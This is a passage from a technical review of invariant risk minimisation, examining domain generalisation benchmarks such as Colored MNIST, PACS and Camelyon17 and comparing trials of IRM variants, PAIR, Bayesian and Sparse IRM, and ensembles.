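|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 0.1 |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 63.0 ± 0.2 | 63.5 ± 0.1 |
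| TerraIncognita | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 42.0 ± 1.8 | 40.7 ± 0.7 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 56.3 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 87.3 ± 0.2 |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 73.3 ± 2.1 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |

The ranking gave each method +1 for every dataset where its mean lay above ERM's standard-error range and −1 for every dataset where its mean lay below it. IRM scored −1 on the diversity datasets and 0 on the correlation datasets. V-REx scored −1 on the diversity datasets and +1 on the correlation datasets, where it tied for first with GroupDRO. No method scored above ERM on both groups of datasets.

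This ranking counts differences that could easily be due to chance. For example, IRM's −1 on CelebA comes from a gap of 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.3. Only the gains on Colored MNIST are clearly larger than the noise. Ye and colleagues chose hyperparameters with test data on both Colored MNIST and CelebA, but IRM still did no better than ERM on CelebA. If the objection is right, IRM should help when the correlation changes, but it did not clearly help on the two photograph collections with that kind of shift.

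A large correlation shift is also not enough for IRM to work, because $D_{\text{cor}}$ compares training with test data, while IRM needs the correlation to differ between training domains. If colour disagreed with the label 15% of the time in both training domains of Colored MNIST, the shift would still be 0.75, but the colour predictor $0.7X_2$ would have no penalty. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested the effect of adding a training domain. Accuracy in the reversed domain remained far below accuracy in the other domains when colour matched the label 70% of the time in the added domain, but came much closer when colour mostly disagreed with the label there.

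### Accuracy on the line

Another way to examine a dataset is to train many models on it and compare each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains with its accuracy in the test domain. Suppose that three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on the held-out examples, and 66%, 70% and 74% in a new hospital. Better models at home are then also better in the new hospital. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. In the definition used by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, every model must satisfy

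$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{source}})-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{test}})\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The three models satisfy this with $a=2$ and $\epsilon=0.02$.

On Colored MNIST, by contrast, test accuracy falls linearly as training accuracy rises. A model that follows colour on a fraction $c$ of the images and the digit on the rest scores $75+10c$ per cent in the training domains and $75-65c$ per cent at test, so it loses 6.5 points at test for every point it gains in training.

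In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) described one such condition in words in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They wrote that non-causal correlations must reverse at test time or become weak enough relative to noise.

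Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube, so it could miss the condition in untreated patients. Testing the model on images from a second hospital would not reveal this problem if the positive images there also showed tubes.

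However, the lack of a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that a dataset is suitable. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative.

A dataset can contain harmful spurious features even if models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on new ones, because that pattern depends on which models the researchers include. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) retrained only the last layer of networks on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, accuracy in the training hospitals tended to rise while accuracy in the new hospital fell. This inverse relation disappeared when they pooled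 different networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes. They found inverse relations in four of five further datasets.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 ERM models on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. Source accuracy predicted test accuracy well, but models with the same source accuracy still differed considerably in test accuracy. So even on standard datasets, a method could improve results by finding the better of two models with equal source accuracy.

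### Failures hidden in an average

A test domain can also contain a group of examples on which models with higher overall accuracy do worse. For example, one model might score 60% on three quarters of the test images and 70% on the remaining quarter, while a second model scores 80% and 50%. The second model is ten points more accurate overall (72.5% compared with 62.5%) but 20 points less accurate on the smaller group.

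Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which test examples each model classified correctly, and used gradient descent to select the examples on which source and test accuracy had the lowest correlation. They then measured the correlation on models not used in the selection. The table shows the largest subset for which they report a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower).

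| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation over the full test sets was strongly positive, at 0.86 for the X-rays, 0.89 for TerraIncognita and 0.81 for PACS. Random subsets gave similar values, and the most frequently misclassified examples gave values near zero, so the method was not just selecting difficult images. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

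These subsets are evidence that standard datasets contain examples on which invariance might help. But the method picks examples because the better models fail on them, so nobody would encounter a whole subset as a new domain. The study also did not test whether IRM does better on the subsets. PACS, one of the most widely used datasets in this field, offers the least room for a benefit from invariance.

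### Pretraining that may already cover the test domain

In most of these image benchmarks, training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether success on a "new" domain might come from this pretraining. They compared training only the last layer, which keeps the pretrained features unchanged, with training the whole network. All the results below are for ERM on ResNet-50.

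| Test domain | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | Images and labels | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.4 ± 0.1 |
| PACS, sketches | Images and labels | 45.9 ± 1.7 | 77.1 ± 2.5 |
| Office-Home, average | Images and labels | 67.9 ± 0.2 | 65.5 ± 0.2 |
| Office-Home, average | Images without labels | 43.4 ± 0.1 | 57.3 ± 0.3 |

Learning new features from the training domains did not improve accuracy on photographs in PACS but raised it by 31 points on sketches, which resemble ImageNet much less. On Office-Home it lowered accuracy only when the pretraining had used labels. Yu and colleagues concluded that pretraining with labels leaks information about the test domain. Fine-tuning may also damage features that were already good, as they note, so the comparison does not measure the leak exactly. Either way, an invariance penalty has little to improve in a network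 that recognises photographs before it sees the training domains.

They then ranked ten methods again under a revised protocol, using pretraining without labels and, on the two datasets with six domains, two test domains at a time. IRM rose from ninth to seventh place with both types of network they tried. Its average was still below ERM's, by 0.2 points in each case, compared with 2.1 points under the old protocol.

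### One test domain or several

Yu and colleagues also recommend using several test domains because it is easier to tune a model to one domain than to three. They measured how much better oracle selection did than source validation. When one set of hyperparameters had to serve three test domains instead of one, this advantage fell by 35% to 79%. In one split of NICO++, for example, the advantage fell from 1.26 points to 0.72. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that researchers repeatedly evaluate on the same public test domains, so these are no longer strictly unseen.

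A single test domain can also make a model look invariant when it is not. Suppose a model uses the digit rule on 80% of Colored MNIST images and the reverse of the colour rule on the other 20%. At $b=0.9$ it scores $0.8\times75+0.2\times90=78\%$, three points more than the digit rule alone, but at $b=0.1$ it scores only 62%.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, found that the ranking of real methods depends on the test domain in a similar way. They tested models at 19 values of $b$, from 0.05 to 0.95. At the usual 0.9, IRM-Game, which trains a separate classifier for each domain and averages their outputs, did best of three methods, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. Below 0.4 the order reversed. IRM-Game's accuracy varied by 8.8 points between its best and worst test settings, and IRMv1's by 3.4.

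The same study compared IRMv1 with ERM on other datasets, again averaging over several test domains. The first two datasets in the table are artificial. One has objects with misleading colours, and the other combines photographs with misleading digits. In CelebA, the task was to recognise smiles, and hair colour was the spurious feature. The ± values are standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM's best minus worst domain |
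|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-Object | 41.1 ± 1.4 | 64.4 ± 0.2 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 ± 1.3 | 61.5 ± 0.3 | 85.5 |
| CelebA | 72.4 ± 0.3 | 72.5 ± 0.4 | 10.7 |
| VLCS | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 62.7 ± 0.3 | 12.4 |
| PACS | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 14.3 |

IRMv1 gained more than 20 points where ERM's accuracy collapsed in some domains, and almost nothing elsewhere. This partly supports the objection, since hair colour harmed ERM much less than the artificial features did. But IRMv1 narrowed the gap between the best and worst domains in CelebA only from 10.7 to 10.2 points, so it also failed to correct most of the problem that did exist.

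### Whether the missing shift matters in practice

Practitioners cannot choose which distribution shifts they face. If the correlations in ordinary photographs rarely reverse, then a benchmark of ordinary photographs is the right basis for choosing a method for ordinary use, and a method that helps only on constructed data has little practical value.

How likely a reversal must be to justify using the invariant rule depends on the harm it would cause. In Colored MNIST, predicting from the digit's shape instead of its colour is ten percentage points less accurate in a domain like the training ones, and 65 points more accurate in one where the colour correlation is reversed. Using shape therefore gives higher expected accuracy only if more than $10/75$, or about 13%, of future domains are reversed. For a diagnostic system, where one unnoticed failure could harm many patients, a much smaller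 chance of reversal might justify the lower accuracy in ordinary domains.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a correlation which holds across the test data as a whole can still harm the same subgroup in every domain while the average looks good. They are responding to a related view, that such a correlation is not spurious. The possible harm to subgroups is a sound reason to report their results, but it does not show that IRM would improve them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations. Such data would test invariance on real shifts.

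### Stability between runs

If the objection is right, IRM may still have a benefit that the standard datasets cannot show. But the objection does not explain why IRM's results differ between runs, because they also vary widely where the shift suits the method. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, IRM's standard error on Colored MNIST corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 points between repetitions, compared with 1.6 for ERM. IRM's standard error was larger than ERM's on six of the seven datasets and equal on the other. If the two methods were equally stable, all six differences would fall in the same direction only about 3% of the time. V-REx's standard errors were not consistently larger than ERM's.

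Those repetitions redrew the hyperparameters, whereas Zhang, Sharma and colleagues changed only the seed and found a standard deviation of 0.3 points in IRMv1's average accuracy on Colored MNIST. Averaging over 19 test settings hides part of the variation. A model that follows colour on a fraction $c$ of the images loses $65c$ points in the usual test domain, $b=0.9$, but only $25c$ on average, so the standard deviation in that domain was probably closer to one point, which is still much less than 4.2.

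Yu and colleagues' results suggest the same cause. On DomainNet, the figure after ± for IRM fell from 2.8 under the old protocol to 0.1 under the new one, in which they searched for hyperparameters once and then reran the chosen ones with two more seeds. They also changed the pretraining and the test domains and trained for three times as many steps, so the single search may not be the only reason for the drop.

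In Teney and colleagues' results on Camelyon17, accuracy in the new hospital varied between ten networks originally trained with different seeds, while the seed for retraining the last layer made little difference. This fits the earlier evidence that the spread comes mainly from the features learned in ordinary training.

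## Trials of changes to how invariant risk minimisation is trained

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the causes of IRM's failures: better starting points, penalty weights that adapt during training, smaller batches, protection against overfitting, and stronger penalties. Most trials of these remedies relied heavily on Colored MNIST, where choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy can produce gains that vanish when they are chosen using validation data from the source domains. A trial is therefore convincing only if it tuned the competing methods equally, chose settings without test data and used other datasets too. A remedy for instability should both raise the mean and narrow the spread between runs. The spreads below come mostly from rerunning chosen settings with new seeds, so they don't show how much a fresh hyperparameter search would change the results.

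### Poor starting points: rich feature construction

IRMv1 depends heavily on what the network has learned before the penalty takes effect. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou proposed first collecting several different sets of features with an algorithm called rich feature construction.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, stop before it overfits, and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
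2. Train a second network to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. The first network's features fail on the second group, so the new network has to find others.
3. For a further round, split the examples again by the latest network's errors and minimise the largest loss over all the groups so far.
4. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear output layer for each. Its shared features must then contain what every earlier network used.
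5. Apply IRMv1 or another objective to the shared features, either keeping them frozen or letting training adjust them.

On Colored MNIST, the first network predicts the label from colour, so the first group contains the images whose colour matches the label and the second contains the rest. A rule based on colour is wrong on every image in the second group, while a rule based on the digit is right on about 75% of each group. Minimising the larger of the two groups' losses therefore pushes the second network towards using the digit.

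IRMv1 reached 69.9 ± 0.6% accuracy on Colored MNIST with frozen features from two rounds, compared with 68.9 ± 1.1% after ordinary initial training. Fragile methods gained far more, with IGA rising from 50.7 ± 4.2% to 70.0 ± 0.8%. IRMv1 did worse, at 66.5 ± 1.5%, when training could still adjust the features. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou used test accuracy to tune the hyperparameters for all of these results.

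Their trial on Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, is much stronger evidence because it used five seeds and source validation. The table gives accuracy at the new hospital, with standard deviations.

| Features | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6 ± 6.8 |
| Two rounds, adjustable | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 4.2 |
| Two rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.0 ± 2.1 |
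| Three rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.5 |

Training IRMv1 on frozen features from two rounds raised its mean accuracy by more than nine percentage points and cut the standard deviation by two thirds. If results are normally distributed, drops in variance as large as those observed would occur by chance about 4% of the time for IRMv1 and 3% of the time for ERM. Choosing hyperparameters using data from a separate hospital gave nearly the same accuracies, 79.1% for IRMv1 and 78.6% for ERM. With the frozen features, test accuracy changed smoothly with the penalty weight, rather than erratically as it had after ordinary training.

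However, ERM gained as much as IRMv1, so the invariance penalty added nothing once the features were good. The number of rounds is also a new hyperparameter with a large effect. The third network was poor on its own, at 61.8 ± 10.2%, and including its features lowered the score by about five points. These are the inventors' own figures, but the trial meets all three conditions and shows a smaller spread and a higher mean.

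### Conflict between training loss and penalty: PAIR

Chen and colleagues designed Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR) to address two problems. The scalar condition allows mixed solutions, and the gradients of the training loss conflict with those of the penalty. PAIR adds the V-REx penalty as a third objective to rule out the mixed solutions.

In their two-bit example, the digit-plus-colour predictor has a lower IRMv1 loss than the digit-only predictor at any $\lambda$. The digit-only predictor has a risk of 0.18 in both training domains, while the digit-plus-colour predictor has risks of 0.12 and 0.22, a variance of about 0.0023. Adding V-REx with a weight above roughly 10 is enough to give the digit-only predictor the lower loss. Chen and colleagues proved that, in the two-bit setting, adding V-REx restores exactly the set of predictors that the original IRM constraint allows.

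To handle the conflict between gradients, PAIR uses an optimiser that recomputes the objectives' weights at every step. Training begins with the ordinary loss alone. The optimiser then aims for a balance between the three objectives,

$$p_1L_{\text{ERM}}=p_2L_{\text{IRM}}=p_3L_{\text{V-REx}},$$

where the numbers $p_i$ state how strongly the user prefers a low value of each. At each step it looks for a weighted combination of the three gradients that moves the losses towards this balance, while making sure that the objective furthest out of balance does not get worse. Gradients of the last layer are enough to compute the weights, which saves time in a large network.

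Chen and colleagues mostly used preferences of 1, $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. With these, a training risk of 0.5 would balance an IRMv1 penalty of $5\times10^{-11}$, far below what noisy data allow, so the preferences in effect prioritise invariance. They must still be chosen, but results on a modified Colored MNIST were not very sensitive to the choice, and an exhaustive search over fixed weights found nothing better than PAIR.

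The next table gives test accuracy over ten runs on Colored MNIST and on the counterexample in which the digit is wrong only 10% of the time.

| Method | Standard task | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |

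PAIR has a higher mean than IRMv1 and less than half its spread on both tasks. But V-REx alone gives nearly the same improvement over IRMv1, and PAIR's lead over V-REx is not statistically significant on either task. When both penalties are present, adaptive weights help, since fixed weights gave lower means and larger spreads.

On six *WILDS* datasets, PAIR scored higher than IRM every time and higher than ERM on all but the wildlife cameras (27.9 against 30.8) and the cell images (28.8 against 29.9). On Camelyon17 it scored 74.0 ± 7.0%, compared with 64.2 ± 8.1% for IRM and 70.3 ± 6.4% for ERM, so its mean was higher but its results were almost as unstable. The IRM figures are nearly identical to those in *WILDS*, which suggests that Chen and colleagues reused them and did not retune IRM. Adding V-REx to IRM with fixed weights raised the score on the cell images from 8.2% to 28.7%, and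 PAIR's optimiser added only another 0.1 points.

PAIR also includes a rule for choosing among trained models. It scores each model by how well its ordinary loss and its invariance penalties meet the preferred balance, so a model with high validation accuracy but a large penalty can be rejected. In DomainBed's Colored MNIST under source validation, this rule raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed domain from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still far worse than guessing. Accuracy in the other two domains fell by 4.9 and 7.8 points, so the average barely changed.

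On TerraIncognita, the rule raised IRMv1's accuracy at its worst camera location by 1.4 points but lowered the average over the four locations from 44.9% to 41.1%. On PACS, where Chen and colleagues used test-domain data, the average rose by 1.6 points. They say the rule reduces variance, meaning differences between domains. The comparison has no error bars, so it does not show whether repeated searches would give more similar results with the rule.

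### Large batches

The original Colored MNIST code computes every update from the whole training set, and most later variants copied this. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues suspected that full-batch training lacks the randomness that helps an optimiser leave a poor local minimum. They compared batches of 50,000 and about 1,000 images for seven variants, with ten runs each. The table gives accuracy averaged over 19 test settings, which range from colour nearly always matching the label to colour nearly always contradicting it. IRMv0 is a version of IRMv1 that trains the classifier instead of fixing it at 1.0.

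| Method | Full batch | Small batch |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 | 68.33 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39 | 68.37 |
| IRM-Game | 65.69 | 67.73 |
| V-REx | 67.42 | 68.42 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.93 | 68.71 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.72 | 68.81 |
| Fishr | 67.88 | 68.69 |
| Average | 67.02 | 68.44 |

All seven methods improved, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1. Part of the apparent ranking of IRM variants therefore came from their shared training recipe. The spread between seeds fell less, with the average standard deviation going from 0.34 to 0.25 points and IRMv1's only from 0.33 to 0.31. But accuracy became more even across the 19 test settings, and the difference between IRM-Game's best and worst settings dropped from 8.8 points to 1.7.

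Three techniques designed for large batches helped less. The best of them was sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the network to keep a low loss even when its weights change slightly. It raised the average to 67.63%.

Better tuning or longer training, rather than batch size, could explain some of the gain. The small-batch runs had a new search over penalty weight, learning rate and length of initial training, while the full-batch runs kept their original hyperparameters. The small-batch runs also made several thousand updates in 200 passes through the data, while the full-batch runs made 500 updates in 500 passes.

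Small batches also make the penalty estimate noisier, which should hurt IRMv1, although the estimate is far less noisy with a batch of 1,000 than with one of 32. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found a similar improvement on coloured pictures of clothing, built in the same way as Colored MNIST. They used only small batches on their photograph datasets, so they did not compare batch sizes there. Large benchmarks already train in small batches, so large batches can't explain IRM's weak results in them.

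### Overfitting in large networks: Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) attributes IRM's poor results with deep networks mainly to overfitting, which makes the penalty vanish. IRMv1 tests one classifier, while Bayesian IRM considers the posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible classifier given the features and labels. If the features are invariant, this distribution should be the same in every domain. Bayesian IRM estimates the penalty from many plausible classifiers, so a close fit to a few examples is less likely to hide a difference between domains. Lin and colleagues reported that the method consistently beat earlier versions of IRM on four datasets.

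Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, started from the problem that large networks are easier to train but overfit more, and that overfitting harms IRM more than it harms ERM. They kept the large network but switched off many of its connections during training, which limits how much it can memorise. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), describes its own finite-sample analysis as the first correct one for the original sparse formulation.

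Other researchers have tested both methods as baselines. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues wrote their own implementation of Sparse IRM because its official code was not yet public. Over ten runs on two artificial datasets with misleading colours or digits, IRMv1 scored 64.4% and 61.5%, Bayesian IRM 65.1% and 63.0%, and Sparse IRM 65.0% and 62.2%. The gains over IRMv1 are small but mostly larger than the seed noise. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.4 points for all three methods, so the gains did not come with greater stability.

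Widening the hidden layers of the Colored MNIST network beyond the usual 390 units reduced the accuracy of nearly every method. Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM were among the three that held up best at 800 units or more, as their inventors' explanation predicts.

In tests by independent researchers, neither method has clearly beaten ERM on photographs and drawings. The table also includes Yoshida and Slavakis's rerun of Bayesian IRM, which used three seeds. The two groups used different test domains, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

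| Test | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | Sparse IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, PACS | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 69.3 ± 0.3 | 69.5 ± 0.4 |
| Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, VLCS | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 62.7 ± 0.3 | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 62.9 ± 0.3 |
| Yoshida and Slavakis, PACS | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 75.5 ± 1.4 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | – |
| Yoshida and Slavakis, VLCS | 57.7 ± 0.3 | 58.4 ± 0.5 | 56.7 ± 1.9 | – |

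In the second group's runs, Bayesian IRM had a larger spread than IRMv1 on both datasets, but three seeds are too few to establish a difference of that size. Both papers also propose rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune the baselines thoroughly.

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, tested Bayesian IRM and PAIR without proposing a competing method. With three seeds, average accuracy over Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS was 77.4% for ERM, 78.1% for IRMv1, 75.0% for Bayesian IRM and 75.5% for PAIR. These averages are weak evidence about which method is best because they stopped training early at a threshold chosen to make the methods' test accuracies as similar as possible.

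The study focused on calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is equally overconfident in every domain is closer to invariant than one whose overconfidence varies. The variance of the calibration error across domains averaged 31.1 for IRMv1, 20.2 for Bayesian IRM, 17.0 for PAIR and 13.4 for ordinary training (ERM). Bayesian IRM and PAIR were therefore more even than IRMv1 on average, but less even than ERM. Information-bottleneck IRM, which also penalises the variance of the network's features, had the lowest average, at 9.4. Its accuracy varied less between seeds than IRMv1's on all three datasets, but its mean accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

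### A weak penalty: the extrapolation variants

Yoshida and Slavakis tried to strengthen the penalty when training domains are similar by imitating more extreme domains. For each domain $e$, they first replaced the square of the average gradient with $\mathcal{J}_e$, the average of the squared gradients of single examples. Because $\mathcal{J}_e$ is an average over the data, weighted sums of it across domains correspond to mixtures of domains, and negative weights correspond to domains beyond the observed range.

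Their first variant, mm-IRMv1, uses the worst such mixture. With $m$ training domains and a smallest allowed weight $\alpha$, which may be negative, the penalty is

$$(1-m\alpha)\max_e\mathcal{J}_e+\alpha\sum_e\mathcal{J}_e.$$

The second, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of $\mathcal{J}_e$ across domains to its sum, with a weight $\gamma$.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, extrapolation widens the gap between the penalties on the digit and colour predictors. Under squared loss, the digit predictor $0.5X_1$ has $\mathcal{J}_e=0.19$ in both training domains, while the colour predictor $0.7X_2$ has 0.18 in one and 0.32 in the other. A plain average gives 0.19 for the digit and 0.25 for colour. With $\alpha=-1$, the digit's penalty is still 0.19, but colour's rises to 0.46. However, like the squared penalty estimate from small batches, the new penalty favours small outputs, so a high $\lambda$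 pulls even the digit predictor towards zero.

The effect on Colored MNIST depended on the size of the network. The table gives accuracy over three seeds.

| Method | Small network, 0.3 million parameters | ResNet-18, 11.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 65.7 ± 1.6 | 64.7 ± 0.5 |
| v-IRMv1 | 65.9 ± 1.6 | 68.1 ± 0.4 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 67.0 ± 1.0 | 66.8 ± 0.6 |

Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the reversal to the maximum over domains in mm-IRMv1. The domain with the largest $\mathcal{J}_e$ can change abruptly during training, and the gradient changes with it. They argue that these jumps harm a large network more. v-IRMv1's gain on the large network is well outside the noise, but mm-IRMv1's advantage on the small one is 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.1, so it could be chance.

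The best results for mm-IRMv1 came from a linear regression problem with only ten parameters. When the two training domains had noise levels of 0.2 and 1, it reduced the error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 ± 0.15 to 0.22 ± 0.06. With levels of 0.2 and 2, the error fell from 0.49 ± 0.84 to 0.22 ± 0.37, but the standard deviation was still larger than the mean, which suggests that some runs still failed badly.

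On the photographs and drawings in PACS and VLCS, v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1 had a larger spread of results than IRMv1. On PACS, IRMv1 scored 75.5 ± 1.4%, v-IRMv1 75.9 ± 3.8% and mm-IRMv1 72.7 ± 3.9%, all below ERM's 76.7 ± 0.6%. On VLCS, IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 both averaged 58.4%, but the standard deviation was 0.5 points for IRMv1 and 2.1 for v-IRMv1. mm-IRMv1 reached 59.0 ± 1.1%. Averaged over four datasets (these two, Colored MNIST and coloured clothing images), v-IRMv1 improved on IRMv1 by about one point. Most of that improvement came from Colored MNIST, where settings were chosen using test data.

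Yoshida and Slavakis used source validation on PACS and VLCS, but their tuning was unequal on all four datasets. They fixed $\lambda$ for every method, then tried ten values of $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ for their own variants, with no equivalent search for plain IRMv1. These figures come from Yoshida and Slavakis themselves.

### Keeping the two-level problem: meta-learned IRM and BLOC-IRM

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, went back to the two-level optimisation that IRMv1 had replaced with a penalty, using a technique developed for learning new tasks quickly. For each training domain $i$, their algorithm takes a trial gradient step that lowers the loss in that domain, then measures the loss of the adjusted network in the other domains. It changes the original weights to reduce these second losses, plus a term for their standard deviation. To first order,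 the loss in domain $j$ after a trial step of length $\alpha$ is

$$R^j(\theta-\alpha g_i)\approx R^j(\theta)-\alpha\,g_i\cdot g_j,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss in domain $i$. The loss is lower when the two gradients point the same way, so the method rewards changes that help in both domains at once. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou used this expansion to argue that the method amounts to combining V-REx with Fish, an existing method that aligns the domains' gradients. They therefore left it out of their own experiments.

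Over ten runs on Colored MNIST, meta-learned IRM reached 70.4 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 66.9 ± 2.5% for IRMv1 and 68.6 ± 1.2% for V-REx. Its smaller spread than IRMv1's is unlikely to be due to chance. When Bae and colleagues removed the standard-deviation term, accuracy fell to 64.2 ± 3.2%. When they used the same domain for the trial step and the second loss, it fell to 13.6 ± 6.6%, about the level of ERM, so the method needs different domains for the two.

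Meta-learned IRM was less stable on harder versions of the task. With five classes and five colours, it scored 74.0 ± 3.6%, against 62.0 ± 2.4% for IRMv1. With ten classes, it scored 73.4 ± 3.2%, against 58.6 ± 2.5%. In both cases its mean was 12 to 15 points higher than IRMv1's, but its spread was also larger. With half the training data, meta-learned IRM scored 68.3 ± 2.3%, while IRMv1 fell to 58.5 ± 2.5%.

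Bae and colleagues then added a second spurious feature, a small patch in the corner of the image. IRMv1's accuracy dropped to 13.4 ± 0.3%, so its results were stable but its predictions were mostly wrong. Meta-learned IRM scored 54.5 ± 4.0%, and only 58.1% in a domain resembling the training data. Its predictions were similar across domains largely because they were little better than guessing.

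Their one test outside images used sentences labelled by sentiment, with punctuation as the spurious feature. With 25% of the labels flipped, the two methods scored about the same, at 62.2 ± 1.8% and 62.0 ± 1.9%. Without flipped labels, meta-learned IRM scored 73.0 ± 0.7% and the other method 67.4 ± 1.4%. The stopping rule uses only the training domains and ends training once their validation losses are similar enough. These results again come from the method's inventors and include no test on ordinary photographs.

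Zhang, Sharma and colleagues proposed BLOC-IRM alongside their work on batch size. This method also keeps two levels of optimisation. It gives each domain its own classifier, updates each classifier with one gradient step, and averages them into a shared one. It then trains the features while penalising the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to that shared classifier. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues reported that BLOC-IRM had the highest mean accuracy on all seven of their datasets, including 70.3 ± 0.2% on PACS and 63.6 ± 0.4% on VLCS.

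Yoshida and Slavakis reran BLOC-IRM on a different selection of test domains. It beat IRMv1 by 2.5 points on Colored MNIST, which supports that part of the original claim. But it scored four points below IRMv1 on PACS (71.3 ± 1.9%) and seven points below on VLCS (51.2 ± 5.4%), where its standard deviation was about ten times IRMv1's.

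## Trials of weight averaging and ensembles

Changing the objective is meant to make each run end at a better solution. An alternative is to let runs differ and combine several models into one predictor. An ensemble averages the models' predictions, while weight averaging averages their weights to produce a single new network. Neither method requires an invariance penalty, and most of the experiments used ERM.

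### What averaging predictions can remove

Suppose $n$ models each predict a number for the same image. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that number between runs and $\rho$ the average correlation between two runs. The variance of the averaged prediction is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\sigma^2.$$

The same formula gives the variance of the mean score over correlated reruns. But averaging scores only improves the estimate of a method's performance, and doesn't produce a better predictor as averaging predictions does.

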